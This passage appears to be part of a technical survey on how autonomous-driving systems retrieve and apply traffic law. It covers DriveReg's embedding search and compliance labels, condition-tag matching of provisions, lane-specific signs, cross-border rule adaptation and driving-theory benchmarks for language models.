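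To compare the query with the documents, DriveReg uses an embedding model, which turns text into vectors much as RAG-Driver's networks do with video. Texts about similar things get similar vectors. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The term q · p is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two vectors, and ‖q‖ is the length of q. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

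Real embeddings are long. The model that DriveReg uses for paragraphs produces 1,536 numbers for each text. With invented vectors of only two numbers, each of length 1, the calculation for the Los Angeles left turn might look like this:

| Text | Vector | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Query: turning left on green, car approaching | (0.8, 0.6) | |
| Section 21801, left turns | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 |
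| Section 21800, intersections in general | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80 |
| A rule on parking near fire hydrants | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 |

DriveReg first searches by paragraph for wide coverage, taking the most similar paragraphs and keeping those with a similarity of at least 0.28. In the example, this threshold removes the parking rule. To keep the result short, DriveReg then splits the remaining paragraphs into sentences, embeds them with a smaller model, and passes the five most similar sentences to the next stage.

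Similarity indicates that two texts are about the same topic, but not that one applies to the other. In the example, section 21800 scores well even though it excludes junctions with traffic signals. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such over-matching was common when a model used embedding retrieval to match Chinese provisions to types of scene. Splitting paragraphs into sentences could make this worse, because the search could return the general rule in section 21800 without the exclusion, which is in subdivision (e).

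The threshold of 0.28 is also puzzling. In *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum used the same embedding model as DriveReg to compare a sentence about a recession with one about tulips, and got a cosine similarity of 0.70. Another post, *Embedding Results Scale Seems Off*, gives the model's whole range as 0.7 to 1. If DriveReg uses cosine similarity, a minimum of 0.28 would exclude practically nothing, not even the parking rule, and the limit on the number of results would do all the filtering.

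The published formula requires a similarity of *at least* 0.28 and does not define similarity further. The number would make more sense as a maximum distance, where smaller means closer. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so a maximum of 0.28 would correspond to a cosine of 0.86. Anyone rebuilding the system from the paper would have to find out whether 0.28 was meant as a minimum similarity or a maximum distance.

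DriveReg's search performed well in a small test. Cai and colleagues ran four search methods on 20 difficult Boston scenarios and counted how often the top five results included every rule the researchers had marked as relevant. DriveReg's search succeeded in all 20 scenarios, and LLaDA's keyword method succeeded in 11. BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, succeeded in 12. A fourth method, which ranks documents by how likely their wording is to produce the query, succeeded in 10.

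With only 20 scenarios, a perfect score is still compatible with a true success rate of about 86%. The test also did not penalize irrelevant results. And keyword search has advantages that this test may not have captured, such as finding the exact code of a traffic sign. DriveMCP, a newer driver-assistance system from Nadiri, Cina and Rad (2026), therefore adds the two kinds of score together:

S(q, d) = (1 − λ) · BM25(q, d) + λ · cosine(q, d)

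The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers tune it for each collection. Exact words may need more weight in a table of signs than in a statute.

### Judging each action

A second language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives the scene description, the candidate actions and the retrieved sentences. Its prompt contains worked examples and tells it to reason step by step. It first discards the sentences that don't apply to the scene or the maneuver. It then sorts the rest into mandatory rules and safety guidelines, and gives each action two labels:

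- l_c = 1 if the action violates no relevant mandatory rule, and 0 otherwise
- l_s = 1 if the action also follows every retrieved guideline, and 0 otherwise

With each label comes a short reason that refers to the rules involved. The system keeps the actions that pass both tests:

A* = {a ∈ A_cand | l_c(a) = 1 ∧ l_s(a) = 1}

A_cand is the list of candidate actions, and A* is the set that remains.

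In DriveReg, an action can pass the safety test only if it also obeys the mandatory rules, so the safety label alone determines which actions remain. Handbook advice can therefore rule out an action just as a statute can, and only the explanation distinguishes the two. The RoTRA tool for the Highway Code instead lets a car drop a recommendation to obey a legal requirement. DriveReg's stricter approach is probably safer in most situations, but it could leave a car stuck when two pieces of advice conflict.

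A more serious weakness is that an action counts as compliant if it violates none of the *retrieved* rules. If the search misses the rule that forbids a turn, the system will judge the turn compliant and may truthfully explain that no retrieved rule prohibits it. The Prolog reasoner in Wang and colleagues' system can make a similar mistake when it treats missing facts as false.

The language model also has to tell law from advice, and the researchers' labels show that this is difficult. In one of the 2024 scenarios, the self-driving vehicle goes straight through a T-intersection on the through road, and the search finds advice from the driver's manual to make sure others are yielding even if one has the right-of-way. The system labeled continuing at constant speed as neither compliant nor safe, and Cai and colleagues counted this as correct. They counted GPT-4o's answer without the system,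 compliant but unsafe, as wrong. Under the paper's definitions, ignoring advice makes an action unsafe but not unlawful, so GPT-4o's answer seems better.

A developer could reduce this problem by labeling each document with its legal status before the search. When passages conflict, DriveMCP similarly ranks statutes above official sign tables, and sign tables above other guidance. If the conflict remains, it applies the most conservative limit.

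### A right turn on red in Singapore

Local documents can help the system judge an action. In an example from Singapore, the ego vehicle plans to turn right at a red light. The search finds Singapore's rule, so the system labels the turn non-compliant, and therefore unsafe, and removes it from the list.

In Boston, a driver may usually turn right on red after stopping. In Singapore, a right turn crosses oncoming traffic, as a left turn does in Boston. A model that applied the American rule in Singapore would therefore make a particularly dangerous legal error. The researchers moved the system from one city to the other by replacing only the documents. If the rules had been written as logic, somebody would have had to encode Singapore's law first.

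A right turn on red can be unlawful in Boston for a different reason. In one of the 2024 examples, no sign forbids the turn, but a pedestrian is crossing in front of the car. The system labeled turning without yielding as non-compliant. Citing only the general rule that allows right turns on red would have been accurate but would not have justified going.

The system can also correctly distinguish law from advice. At an empty crosswalk in Boston, it labeled accelerating as compliant but not safe, because drivers should be cautious near crosswalks even when nobody is on them.

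### The dataset and the scores

Cai and colleagues built a dataset of 500 scenarios from Boston, Singapore and Los Angeles, annotated with 562 traffic rules, about ten times as many as the largest of the three earlier datasets they compare it with. Of the scenarios, 360 are written descriptions, 120 for each city. Each city has 100 normal cases, which involve one or two straightforward rules, and 20 hard cases, which involve at least three rules or unusual local law, such as a school bus at an intersection with broken signals. The other 140 scenarios use camera images from the nuScenes driving recordings or the researchers' own drives in Los Angeles.

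For each action, the annotators recorded whether it was compliant and whether it was safe. The scores are the percentages of these labels that a system got right. On the written scenarios, averaged over the three cities, they were:

| | Compliance, normal | Compliance, hard | Safety, normal | Safety, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 91% | 86% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4o with retrieved rules | 93% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
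| DriveReg | 98% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The retrieved rules improved compliance most in the hard cases, where they raised GPT-4o's score by 9 points and the scores of four other language models by 7 to 12. In normal cases, all five models gained only 1 to 5 points, presumably because they had already learned the common rules in training. They were less likely to have learned, for instance, that drivers in Boston must stay in the right lane unless they are passing or preparing to turn left.

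The last 4 points in the hard cases came from DriveReg's second stage, which prompts the same model to filter the rules and reason about them in order. The evidence for this gain is weaker because there are only 60 hard scenarios. If each has about 2.5 actions, as in the 2024 version, 4 points amount to about six labels. Averaging over five runs reduces random variation in the model's answers but does not add scenarios.

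On the scenarios with camera images, the scores were lower:

| City | Compliance: GPT-4o | Compliance: DriveReg | Safety: GPT-4o | Safety: DriveReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 86% | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Los Angeles | 91% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Singapore | 84% | 91% | 89% | 93% |

Most of the improvement was again in compliance. GPT-4o could already recognize that driving toward a pedestrian is dangerous, but it had less information about local law. In Los Angeles, access to the documents did not improve the safety score.

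The researchers also compared DriveReg's actions with those of Agent-Driver, an earlier system based on a language model. For each Boston image scenario, they picked one at random from the actions DriveReg had not rejected. It was lawful in 98% of cases, compared with 91% for Agent-Driver. DriveReg scores higher here than for its labels because wrongly rejecting a lawful action doesn't lower the score as long as another lawful action remains. The final choice was random, so, as with Wang and colleagues' reasoner, the cited rules explain only why an action was allowed, not why the car chose it.

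### The scores do not cover the citations

These accuracy scores measure whether the label is right, regardless of the reason given with it. In the Los Angeles example, a system that rejected the left turn under section 21800 would get full marks, the same as one that correctly cited section 21801. So would a system that mentioned only the pedestrian and overlooked the oncoming car. The 99% therefore supports the claim that DriveReg can tell lawful actions from unlawful ones, but it does not measure how often DriveReg's legal explanations are correct.

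The search test on 20 scenarios comes closer, because it checked the results against the rules annotators had marked. But it tested only the search, and the language model could still ignore or misread the right sentence. In the 2024 version, Cai and colleagues wrote that the system gave correct outputs "along with accurate reasoning" for 32 of 35 image scenarios, but they didn't describe how they graded the reasoning. The 2026 dataset lists the relevant rules for every scenario, so researchers could use it to score the citations too.

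The written scenarios also make the task easier than real driving. In the 2024 version, the researchers chose situations by going through Boston's regulations and the driver's manual, so almost every scenario has a matching passage in the collection. A written description also gives the system the facts its author considered important and leaves out the irrelevant details a camera would pick up. Such text makes up 72% of the dataset, so the image scores are a better guide to how the system might perform in a car.

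Even without any documents, GPT-4o labeled 91% of actions correctly in the normal cases, so most of these labels don't depend on looking anything up. A test of legal knowledge needs situations in which local law differs from what a sensible driver would expect. The 2024 version had several, such as turning left on red from one one-way street into another. Massachusetts allows this, but GPT-4o without documents called it unlawful.

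### Two seconds for a reason

The researchers also ran DriveReg in a car in Los Angeles. A human drove while the system judged the possible actions without controlling the car. Cai and colleagues report that it reliably found the relevant rules, and they show two correct decisions, one with a pedestrian crossing while the car had a green light and one at a "No Turn on Red" sign. They don't report how many decisions the system made or how many were wrong. The test shows that the software can run on live camera images. But because a human was driving, most bad decisions would have had no consequences, so the test didn't show how the system copes with situations that its own mistakes create.

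The system took about two seconds per decision when it gave detailed reasons and about one second when it output only the labels. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for the labels-only mode. Accuracy could well be lower in that mode, because the model skips the step-by-step reasoning that was meant to help the full system outperform GPT-4o with the same rules.

A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 27 meters in two seconds. The measured time also seems to exclude the first step, in which the multimodal model describes the scene. In the Los Angeles example, the oncoming car was three seconds away when the vehicle stopped, so it would be about to pass by the time a full explanation appeared, and the explanation would soon be out of date.

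Cai and colleagues argue that one decision per second is enough for high-level choices such as whether to turn, while faster software handles steering and braking. That seems reasonable when a car is waiting at a light, but less convincing when a child runs into the road, because the fast software would have to brake before the legal judgment arrived.

The fast mode in the 2024 version is an intermediate option. It took 0.67 seconds and output the labels and the numbers of the relevant rules. An investigator could look up the rules later but would still need facts that the rule numbers don't include, such as whether the system was waiting for a car or a pedestrian. Storing the scene description and the retrieved sentences with each label would solve this without making the model write more.

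### Mistakes that begin with the camera

Some of DriveReg's errors on real images came from perception, for example when the model mistook a solid lane marking for a broken one. If the ego vehicle is about to change lanes, the search then retrieves a real provision that allows crossing broken lines. The language model cites the provision and applies it correctly, but the car still crosses a line it isn't allowed to cross. As with a logical proof, only a comparison with the actual scene would reveal the error.

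Missed signs cause a similar problem. Another system from the same laboratory, by Han, Wu and colleagues (2025), also used a multimodal language model to describe scenes, and compared the descriptions with a database of traffic regulations. On a real drive with a human driver, the model recognized seven of nine important elements, but one of the two it missed was a sign reading "stop here on red". No search of the database could correct that omission, because the query would not include the sign.

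Nadiri and colleagues measured how such errors affect driving. They tested DriveMCP in a simulator on routes that crossed from one country's rules into another's, and deliberately corrupted its picture of the scene:

| Condition | Violations per 10 km |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.2 |
| No search for traffic rules | 0.9 |
| Misses 10% of speed-limit signs | 0.4 |
| Misses 30% of speed-limit signs | 0.8 |
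| Misreads 10% of speed limits | 0.6 |

Missing three signs in ten led to almost as many violations as having no access to the rules. These violations include speeding, illegal turns and failures to yield, but the paper gives only the combined total, so it doesn't show how often the system would get right-of-way wrong. Unlike DriveReg's labels, the experiment measures violations while driving.

DriveMCP also keeps better records for an investigator. Its traffic rules come in numbered packages, each for one jurisdiction. With every piece of advice, the system stores the package version, the document and the position of the passage it used, so an investigator could later check the exact wording in force. Neither DriveReg paper describes such a version record. Adding one would be easy, since the search already identifies the sentence it returns.

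### Would a newer model still need the search?

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the model behind DriveReg's paragraph search, *text-embedding-ada-002*, is also outdated. OpenAI now lists it as an "older embedding model" with low performance. A current language model would probably make fewer mistakes with the retrieved rules and know more traffic law without them. Retrieval could therefore add less than the 9 points it added in the hard cases.

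A current model can also read much more text at once, so a developer could give it an entire vehicle code instead of five sentences. This would remove the need for a search, which can miss the relevant provision or separate a rule from its exception. It would take longer, and the model might still apply the wrong section. Even a model that had memorized every traffic code would need the documents, because legislatures amend the law after training ends and a reader can check a quoted provision but not a model's memory of it.

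## Selecting only the provisions that apply to the scene

A citation can be on the right topic and still be legally wrong. For example, section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code would be the wrong citation at a junction with signals. Every provision has *conditions of application*, which are facts that must hold before it permits, requires or forbids anything. To pick the right citation, a program has to check these conditions against the scene.

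One article of a statute can contain several sets of conditions. Article 47 of China's road traffic law, in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Road Traffic Safety* (2015), requires drivers to slow down at a crosswalk, to stop if pedestrians are on it, and to make way for pedestrians crossing a road without traffic signals. The first duty depends only on the road, the second also depends on a pedestrian being on the crosswalk, and the third depends on a pedestrian crossing where there are no signals.

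Two numbers describe how well a system selects provisions. *Precision* is the share of the returned provisions that really apply, and *recall* is the share of the applicable provisions that the system returned. In the Los Angeles example, sections 21451(a), 21801(a) and 21950(a) apply. If a search returns five provisions, including the first two of these but not the third, its precision is 2/5, or 0.4, and its recall is 2/3, or 0.67. The F1 score combines them:

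F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is 0.5. Low precision produces citations that don't apply, and low recall leaves out duties.

### A tag for every condition

Jian and colleagues describe provisions and scenes with the same fixed list of 227 tags, each standing for one feature. The tags form a taxonomy that branches from general features into specific ones. Its main branches are the road, infrastructure such as signs and markings, temporary traffic management, the environment, road users and other objects, and digital messages. A tag's name shows its place in the taxonomy, as in "/Road/Intersection/T-intersection".

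The researchers split four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, each covering a single combination of features. Article 43 of the traffic law, for example, forbids overtaking when the vehicle in front is turning left, when it is an ambulance on an emergency run, and at railroad crossings, among other cases. Each of these cases would become a separate provision. Annotators then marked which tags belong to each provision.

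To automate this tagging, the researchers have the language model Qwen3-8B answer a yes-or-no question for each pair of provision and tag: does this law describe a scenario that includes this feature? That makes 70,370 questions for the whole collection. With each question, the model receives a trained prompt for the tag, which consists of 20 vectors that take the place of words. Training changes only these vectors and leaves the model itself alone. It minimizes

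−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the annotators gave the provision this tag and 0 if they didn't, and p is the probability that the model gives to "Yes". If the right answer is yes, a p of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a p of 0.1 costs 2.3, so training pushes the vectors toward confident correct answers.

Once the provisions have tags, retrieval needs no judgment of similarity. The system returns a provision only if

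K ⊆ Q

where K is the set of tags for the provision's conditions and Q is the set of tags for the scene. The symbol means that every tag in K is also in Q. The system adds the more general tags to Q automatically, so a scene at a T-intersection also gets the tags for intersections and roads, and rules about all intersections still match.

### The left turn as a set of tags

With simplified tags made up for this example, the Los Angeles scene is:

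Q = {road, intersection, circular green light, left turn, oncoming vehicle, crosswalk, pedestrian crossing}

| Provision | K | Is K ⊆ Q? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 21451(a), turning on green | {circular green light, left turn} | Yes |
| Section 21801(a), left turns | {left turn, oncoming vehicle} | Yes |
| Section 21950(a), pedestrians | {crosswalk, pedestrian crossing} | Yes |
| Section 21800, intersections in general | {intersection, no traffic signals} | No |

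The rule returns the three provisions that a good explanation would cite and leaves out section 21800, which a search by meaning would rank highly.

If the cameras miss the pedestrian, "pedestrian crossing" is no longer in Q, and the system doesn't select section 21950(a). It gives no warning, because a missing tag looks the same whether the crosswalk is empty or the software failed to detect someone in it. While the oncoming car is approaching, the vehicle still waits, and its explanation is correct but leaves out the pedestrian. Three seconds later, the car has passed. The system still retrieves section 21451(a), which mentions pedestrians, but the scene description contains none. The vehicle could then turn toward the pedestrian and explain that its light is green and nobody has priority.

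A similarity search might have kept section 21950 in this case, since the scene still includes a crosswalk. Strict matching lacks that safety margin. A developer could restore some of it by logging every provision that failed to match by a single tag and having the perception software check again for the missing feature. An investigator could also use the log to see which provisions were rejected.

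Tags are also too coarse to show whether some conditions are met. The tag "oncoming vehicle" applies to a car half a mile away as well as to one at 130 feet, but section 21801 of the California Vehicle Code requires waiting only for a car that is a hazard, and a list of features can't show whether it is. The tags can select the left-turn rule, but a separate calculation has to determine whether that rule requires the car to wait.

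Exceptions are harder still, because adding a tag to Q can bring in more provisions but never removes one. A rule for intersections without signals therefore needs a positive tag such as "no traffic signals", as in the table. Under Article 38 of the Chinese law, a police officer's directions override the traffic lights. If an officer waves a car through a red light, the scene has tags for both, so the system retrieves both the rule on red lights and the rule on officers. Jian and colleagues process the retrieved provisions one after another and collect the results, but do not describe a step that decides which should prevail. The defeasible rules used in logical encodings would be one way to add such a step.

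### How well the tagging works

The matching test measured how accurately each method assigned tags to provisions. Precision is the share of assigned tags that were correct, and recall is the share of correct tags that the method assigned. The researchers trained on four-fifths of the provisions and tested on the rest, repeating this until every provision had been in the test set once.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
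|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly (zero-shot) | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| The same, with step-by-step thinking | 0.939 | 0.230 | 0.348 |
| Fine-tuning the model on tagged provisions | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| A trained prompt for each tag | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

Without fine-tuning, the model found nearly all the right tags but also assigned many wrong ones. A provision with four correct tags would get about 20 tags, 16 of them wrong. One reason is that the model added tags for things that often occur together. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model often added "intersection" or "crosswalk", even when the rule didn't depend on them. After fine-tuning, the model assigned so few tags that it missed most of the correct ones. In the ordinary retrieval method, the model looked up passages in an international standard that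 defines the scene categories, so its score doesn't measure how well searching the laws themselves would work.

With the trained prompts, the same provision would get about five tags, one of them wrong. That is a big improvement, but under the rule K ⊆ Q a single wrong tag can stop the system from retrieving a provision that applies. If a provision on red lights is wrongly tagged "crosswalk", the system will never retrieve it at a light without a crosswalk. Low precision in tagging therefore causes low recall in retrieval. A missing tag has the opposite effect, because a provision with too few conditions turns up in scenes where it doesn't apply. The trained prompts are much better at avoiding missing tags than wrong ones, so a car relying on them would be more likely to overlook a rule than to cite an irrelevant one. Someone should check the tags by hand before a car uses them, which is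 feasible for 310 provisions.

Each tag needed its own trained prompt, because the F1 score fell to 0.260 when all the tags shared one. The length of the prompts hardly mattered, with scores between 0.790 and 0.804 for anything from 5 to 200 vectors. The researchers also tried written definitions of the tags, which scored 0.764 and made the input about 17 times as long. But a lawyer can read and correct a written definition, which isn't possible with 20 vectors. For a system that has to justify its citations, that may be a good enough reason to accept an F1 score 0.04 lower.

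### From provisions to requirements

A provision such as Article 47 still has to become an instruction that a car can follow. Jian and colleagues prompt the same model to first classify the provision as a requirement or a prohibition, based on its wording, and then extract the behavior. The output is a list of mandatory behaviors, such as slowing down in a work zone, and a list of prohibited ones, such as parking there.

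The test used OnSite, a Chinese collection of 5,897 traffic scenarios. The researchers cut these into 104,608 segments wherever a feature such as the road markings changed, then merged segments with identical tags, which left 896 combinations of tags. They wrote the correct requirements for each by hand and compared them with each method's output. One-word F1 measures how many words the two texts share, and two-word F1 does the same for pairs of neighboring words.

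| | Best other method, one-word F1 | Trained prompts, one-word F1 | Best other method, two-word F1 | Trained prompts, two-word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory behaviors | 0.364 | 0.733 | 0.176 | 0.592 |
| Prohibited behaviors | 0.390 | 0.772 | 0.279 | 0.675 |

The paper reports gains of 36.9% and 38.2% in the one-word scores and an improvement of 29.1% in matching. All three are differences in percentage points, although the paper calls the first two relative gains. In relative terms, the one-word scores roughly doubled.

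As with BLEU, a legally wrong answer can score well. "Stop and give way to vehicles" shares five of its six words with "stop and give way to pedestrians", for a score of 0.83, which is higher than the method's average. The third score measures similarity of meaning, and the method got 0.590 for mandatory and 0.695 for prohibited behaviors. But requirements about pedestrians and vehicles are also similar in meaning. None of the three scores measures whether the system retrieved the right provision.

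The scenes also came with their tags already assigned, so the test excluded perception errors such as a camera missing a pedestrian. Only the new method had an index of each provision's conditions, while the competing methods relied on the model's memory or searched the text. The large gain may come mostly from having such an index, however it is made. An index built from the written definitions would have been a useful comparison. All the methods ran on the same model with 8 billion parameters, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how much the index would help a much stronger model of late 2026. Such a model would probably assign far fewer wrong tags without any training.

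### A law layer on the map

Many conditions, such as the location of a crosswalk or junction, are known before the car sets off, so a program can work out in advance which provisions might matter on each stretch of road. Jian and colleagues monitored 20 automated vehicles in a field test and also used their method to attach mandatory and prohibited behaviors to roads in OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. The resulting law layer covers more than 1,500 kilometers in nine areas of the United States and China where driverless taxis operate.

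At the Los Angeles junction, a map could record that section 21950(a) applies as soon as a pedestrian is crossing. The car would then only have to check the changing conditions, which should be faster than searching the code while driving. The car can also use a crosswalk marked on the map to know where to look for pedestrians.

The researchers ran simulated traffic on these maps to show that navigation software can use the layer, but they did not report how often its requirements were legally correct. The requirements for the American areas are especially open to doubt because the paper lists state driver handbooks as its source and no American statutes. A layer built from California's handbook would probably repeat the handbook's overstatement of pedestrians' right-of-way.

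### Which lane does a sign govern?

A sign often applies to only one lane, so a car in the next lane can read it correctly and still follow the wrong rule. At a junction where the left-turn lane has its own red arrow, a car in that lane that mistook the circular green light for its signal would retrieve section 21451(a) and turn against the red arrow.

Map makers can record in advance which lanes a sign or traffic light governs. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a German dataset that explicitly links every sign and traffic light to its lanes. If no such map exists, or a sign is newer than the map, the car has to infer the link from its sensor data.

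In *Reasoning to Regulate*, Luo, Yan and colleagues (2026) train a vision-language model to reason in words about which rules apply to a scene before it answers. In one example, a Chinese sign reserves the innermost lane of the main road for buses between 17:00 and 19:00 on workdays. The model has to read the sign, identify the innermost lane in the scene, and output the rule with that lane's number.

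The MapDR dataset contains only answers, so the researchers had to generate the written reasoning for training. They gave a large model three images: the view from the car, a close-up of the sign, and the lanes seen from above. The model first predicted which lanes the sign applied to and explained its prediction. The researchers then gave it the correct answer and had it write a new explanation without mentioning that it had been given the answer. They tested whether a second model could derive the answer from each explanation, and discarded the explanation if it could not. They kept 4,517 of 11,060 explanations, probably with a bias toward easier signs.

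After learning from these examples and from plain answers, the model practiced with reinforcement learning. It wrote eight answers for each sign, and each earned the reward

R = ½ (matched attributes / all attributes + correct lanes / (predicted lanes + true lanes − correct lanes))

The attributes include the type of rule and the hours when it applies. If the model reads the bus-lane sign perfectly but assigns it to two lanes instead of one, the second fraction is 1 / (2 + 1 − 1), or 0.5, and the reward is 0.75.

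On 1,076 test samples, the finished model had an overall F1 score of 0.723, compared with 0.642 for RuleVLM, an earlier system that answers without reasoning. The finished model was slightly worse at reading the rules, with a precision of 87.7% against 89.3%, so the improvement came from linking them to lanes. Reinforcement learning accounted for some of the improvement, since it raised the score to 0.671 even without written reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, adding written reasoning to the training data lowered the score from 0.642 to 0.564.

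Luo and colleagues call their method more interpretable, and a sentence such as "the sign is directly above lane 8" gives an investigator something to check. But the large model wrote its final explanations after seeing the answers, much as the BDD-X workers wrote theirs after watching the driver. The filter shows that an explanation leads to the right lane, but not that the trained model finds the lane that way. The trained model still got the rule or the lane wrong in 28% of its outputs, too many for a car to cite them without a second source.

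A sign also stays in force after the car has passed it. *Persistent Autoregressive Mapping with Traffic Rules for Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Chang et al., 2025) describes a system that maps the road in squares of about 22 meters and carries the lanes and their rules over from one square to the next. Its F1 score for getting the lane, the rule and the link between them all correct was 0.704. When it didn't carry them over, the score was 0.399, because the system lost each rule when the sign went out of view. The set Q therefore has to include signs the car passed earlier, and an explanation based on one should include where the car saw it.

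### When the law changes or the car crosses a border

Splitting the work into provisions, tags, maps and driving makes it easier to see what a change in the law affects:

| Part | After an amendment | In a new country |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions | Replace the text and record the date it takes effect | Replace the whole collection |
| Condition tags | Tag the new text and check the result | Tag and check every provision |
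| Taxonomy and trained prompts | Extend them only if the law uses a new condition | Add missing features and test the prompts on the new legal language |
| Sign recognition | Usually nothing | Learn the local signs |
| Law layer | Recompute it where the provision applies | Build it for the new roads |
| Planner | Test whether it obeys the new rule | Test it thoroughly, and probably retrain it |

Most amendments would take little work, but one that introduces a new condition would take more. For example, if a legislature introduced special rules for delivery robots and the taxonomy had no tag for them, developers would have to add one, train its prompt, check the existing provisions against it, and train the perception software to recognize the robots.

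Adapting to a new country takes more legal work than comparing traffic signs might suggest. For *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) encoded the rules for 34 Russian traffic signs and looked for equivalents in other countries. France had equivalents for 84% of the signs, Germany and China for 91%, Britain for 97% and Turkey for 100%. They concluded that moving the benchmark to another country mostly means changing what the signs look like. But they left out warning signs and restrictions limited to certain times or vehicles, and much of right-of-way law doesn't appear on signs. The percentages also don't reflect which side of the road traffic uses, and Britain scores higher than Germany even though Germany drives on the right, as Russia does, and Britain drives on the left.

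The wording of the law can also cause errors. In Jian and colleagues' method, the model recognizes mandatory rules partly by words such as "should". The British Highway Code uses "should" for advice, so with the same prompt the system would present that advice as law. The team tested its matching only on Chinese provisions, so it is unknown how well the trained prompts would tag a Californian statute.

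Choosing the wrong country's rules is particularly dangerous because language models tend not to detect the error. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested models on 5,053 multiple-choice questions about scenes from six countries without naming the country. The best off-the-shelf model answered 61.0% correctly, and 77.2% when given the relevant local rule. Adding the rule raised one model's accuracy on questions about what was visible in Japanese scenes from 16.4% to 82.4%. That model could already recognize Japan's triangular stop signs, for instance, but hadn't connected them with the rule. Accuracy dropped noticeably when the rule didn't match the scene, and Ma and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't check whether a rule matched the scene.

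Part of the gain probably came from rules that revealed the answer. The best model scored 65.5% with the rule and no image, higher than its score with the image and no rule. The risk at a border remains, though. A car can determine its position from satellites and its map, so ordinary software should select the country and load only that country's provisions. *DriveCombo* (2026), another benchmark, similarly keeps a separate rule set for each country and states the jurisdiction in every question.

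*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* proposes that countries agree on a standard format for machine-readable traffic rules, with a shared core of concepts that each country can extend. Developers would then not have to build a new taxonomy for every market, though they would still need lawyers to decide which local conditions correspond to the shared concepts.

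Manufacturers can also design a car to satisfy two countries' laws at once. In *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025) consider a British car whose maker wants to sell it in the United States. They rate each rule from 4, for requirements and bans, down to 1, for permissions. When two rules conflict, the one with the higher rating applies, and if the ratings are equal, the new country's rule applies. Both countries' rules on which side of the road to use are mandatory, so the car follows the American rule and drives on the right. But it keeps the British ban on turning at a red light, because American law only permits the turn.

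Waiting at a red light instead of turning is lawful in both Britain and the United States, but the car's explanation must differ. In Britain, it can say that the law forbids the turn. That explanation would be false at the many American lights where the turn is legal and the car waits only because its manufacturer chose that behavior.

Replacing the provisions also doesn't change how the car drives. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), developers currently adapt learned planners by recording human drivers in each new city and training on the recordings, which is slow and expensive. A manufacturer could load a new country's traffic code in minutes, and the car would then cite local law correctly but still drive by the habits of the old country.

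## Testing whether models know and obey right-of-way rules

A car can have the right provision in its database and still misapply or ignore it, so researchers use tests much like the ones a learner driver takes. Written questions test whether a model knows the law, and questions about a particular scene test whether it can apply the law to the vehicles and people there. Simulators and test drives show whether the car yields when it should. The tests get harder in roughly this order, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the next.

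### The theory test

In *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025) modeled their DriveQA benchmark on the written test for an American driver's license. They gave GPT-4o the official handbooks of all 50 states and Washington, D.C., and had it write multiple-choice questions. People then checked the questions against the handbooks and discarded ambiguous ones. The text part of the benchmark has about 26,000 questions, each with an explanation of the correct answer.

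These questions measure knowledge of the law, or at least of the handbooks. In the category for right-of-way and lane selection, the models got these percentages right:

| Model | Question only | With step-by-step reasoning | Plus handbook passages | Plus fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters | 28 | 35 | 56 | 86 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 43 | 50 | 62 | 86 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8 billion | 80 | 80 | 85 | 87 |
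| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 48 | 66 | 69 | 92 |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 58 | 63 | 78 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | | | 97 | |

Fine-tuning raised even the smallest models' scores to 86%, so a model doesn't have to be large to learn this material. GPT-4o scored higher, but it had access to the books it had used to write the questions. On a harder set of 1,249 questions from across the benchmark, its overall score fell from 92% to 79%.

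A question based on the California handbook's overstatement of pedestrians' right-of-way could also mark a legally wrong answer as correct.

Fine-tuning improved the answers more reliably than the explanations. Wei and colleagues used BLEU-4 to compare each model's reasoning with the reference explanation. With handbook passages, Llama-3.2's accuracy across all categories rose from 64% to 83% after fine-tuning, but its BLEU-4 score fell from 0.31 to 0.19. Wei and colleagues suspect that the model fit the training examples too closely. BLEU is a poor measure of legal reasoning, so the explanations may not have become worse, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model with better answers also gives better explanations.

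Results on European theory questions were more modest. In October 2026, Siddig and Georges took models they had trained on German traffic law and tested them on 625 Irish and 963 Austrian questions. The models judged each answer option separately as correct or incorrect. The German training raised their F1 scores by up to 0.082 on the Irish questions and 0.158 on the Austrian ones, though one model's Irish score fell by 0.049. Siddig and Georges attribute the larger Austrian gains to the greater overlap between Austrian and German rules.

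These figures measure improvement over the same models without the training, so they don't show that any of the models would pass the exam. Siddig and Georges left out every question that depended on an image, which removed about half of the Austrian set. Theory tests often use a diagram to ask who goes first at a junction, so the remaining questions probably cover right-of-way less well than the real exam does.

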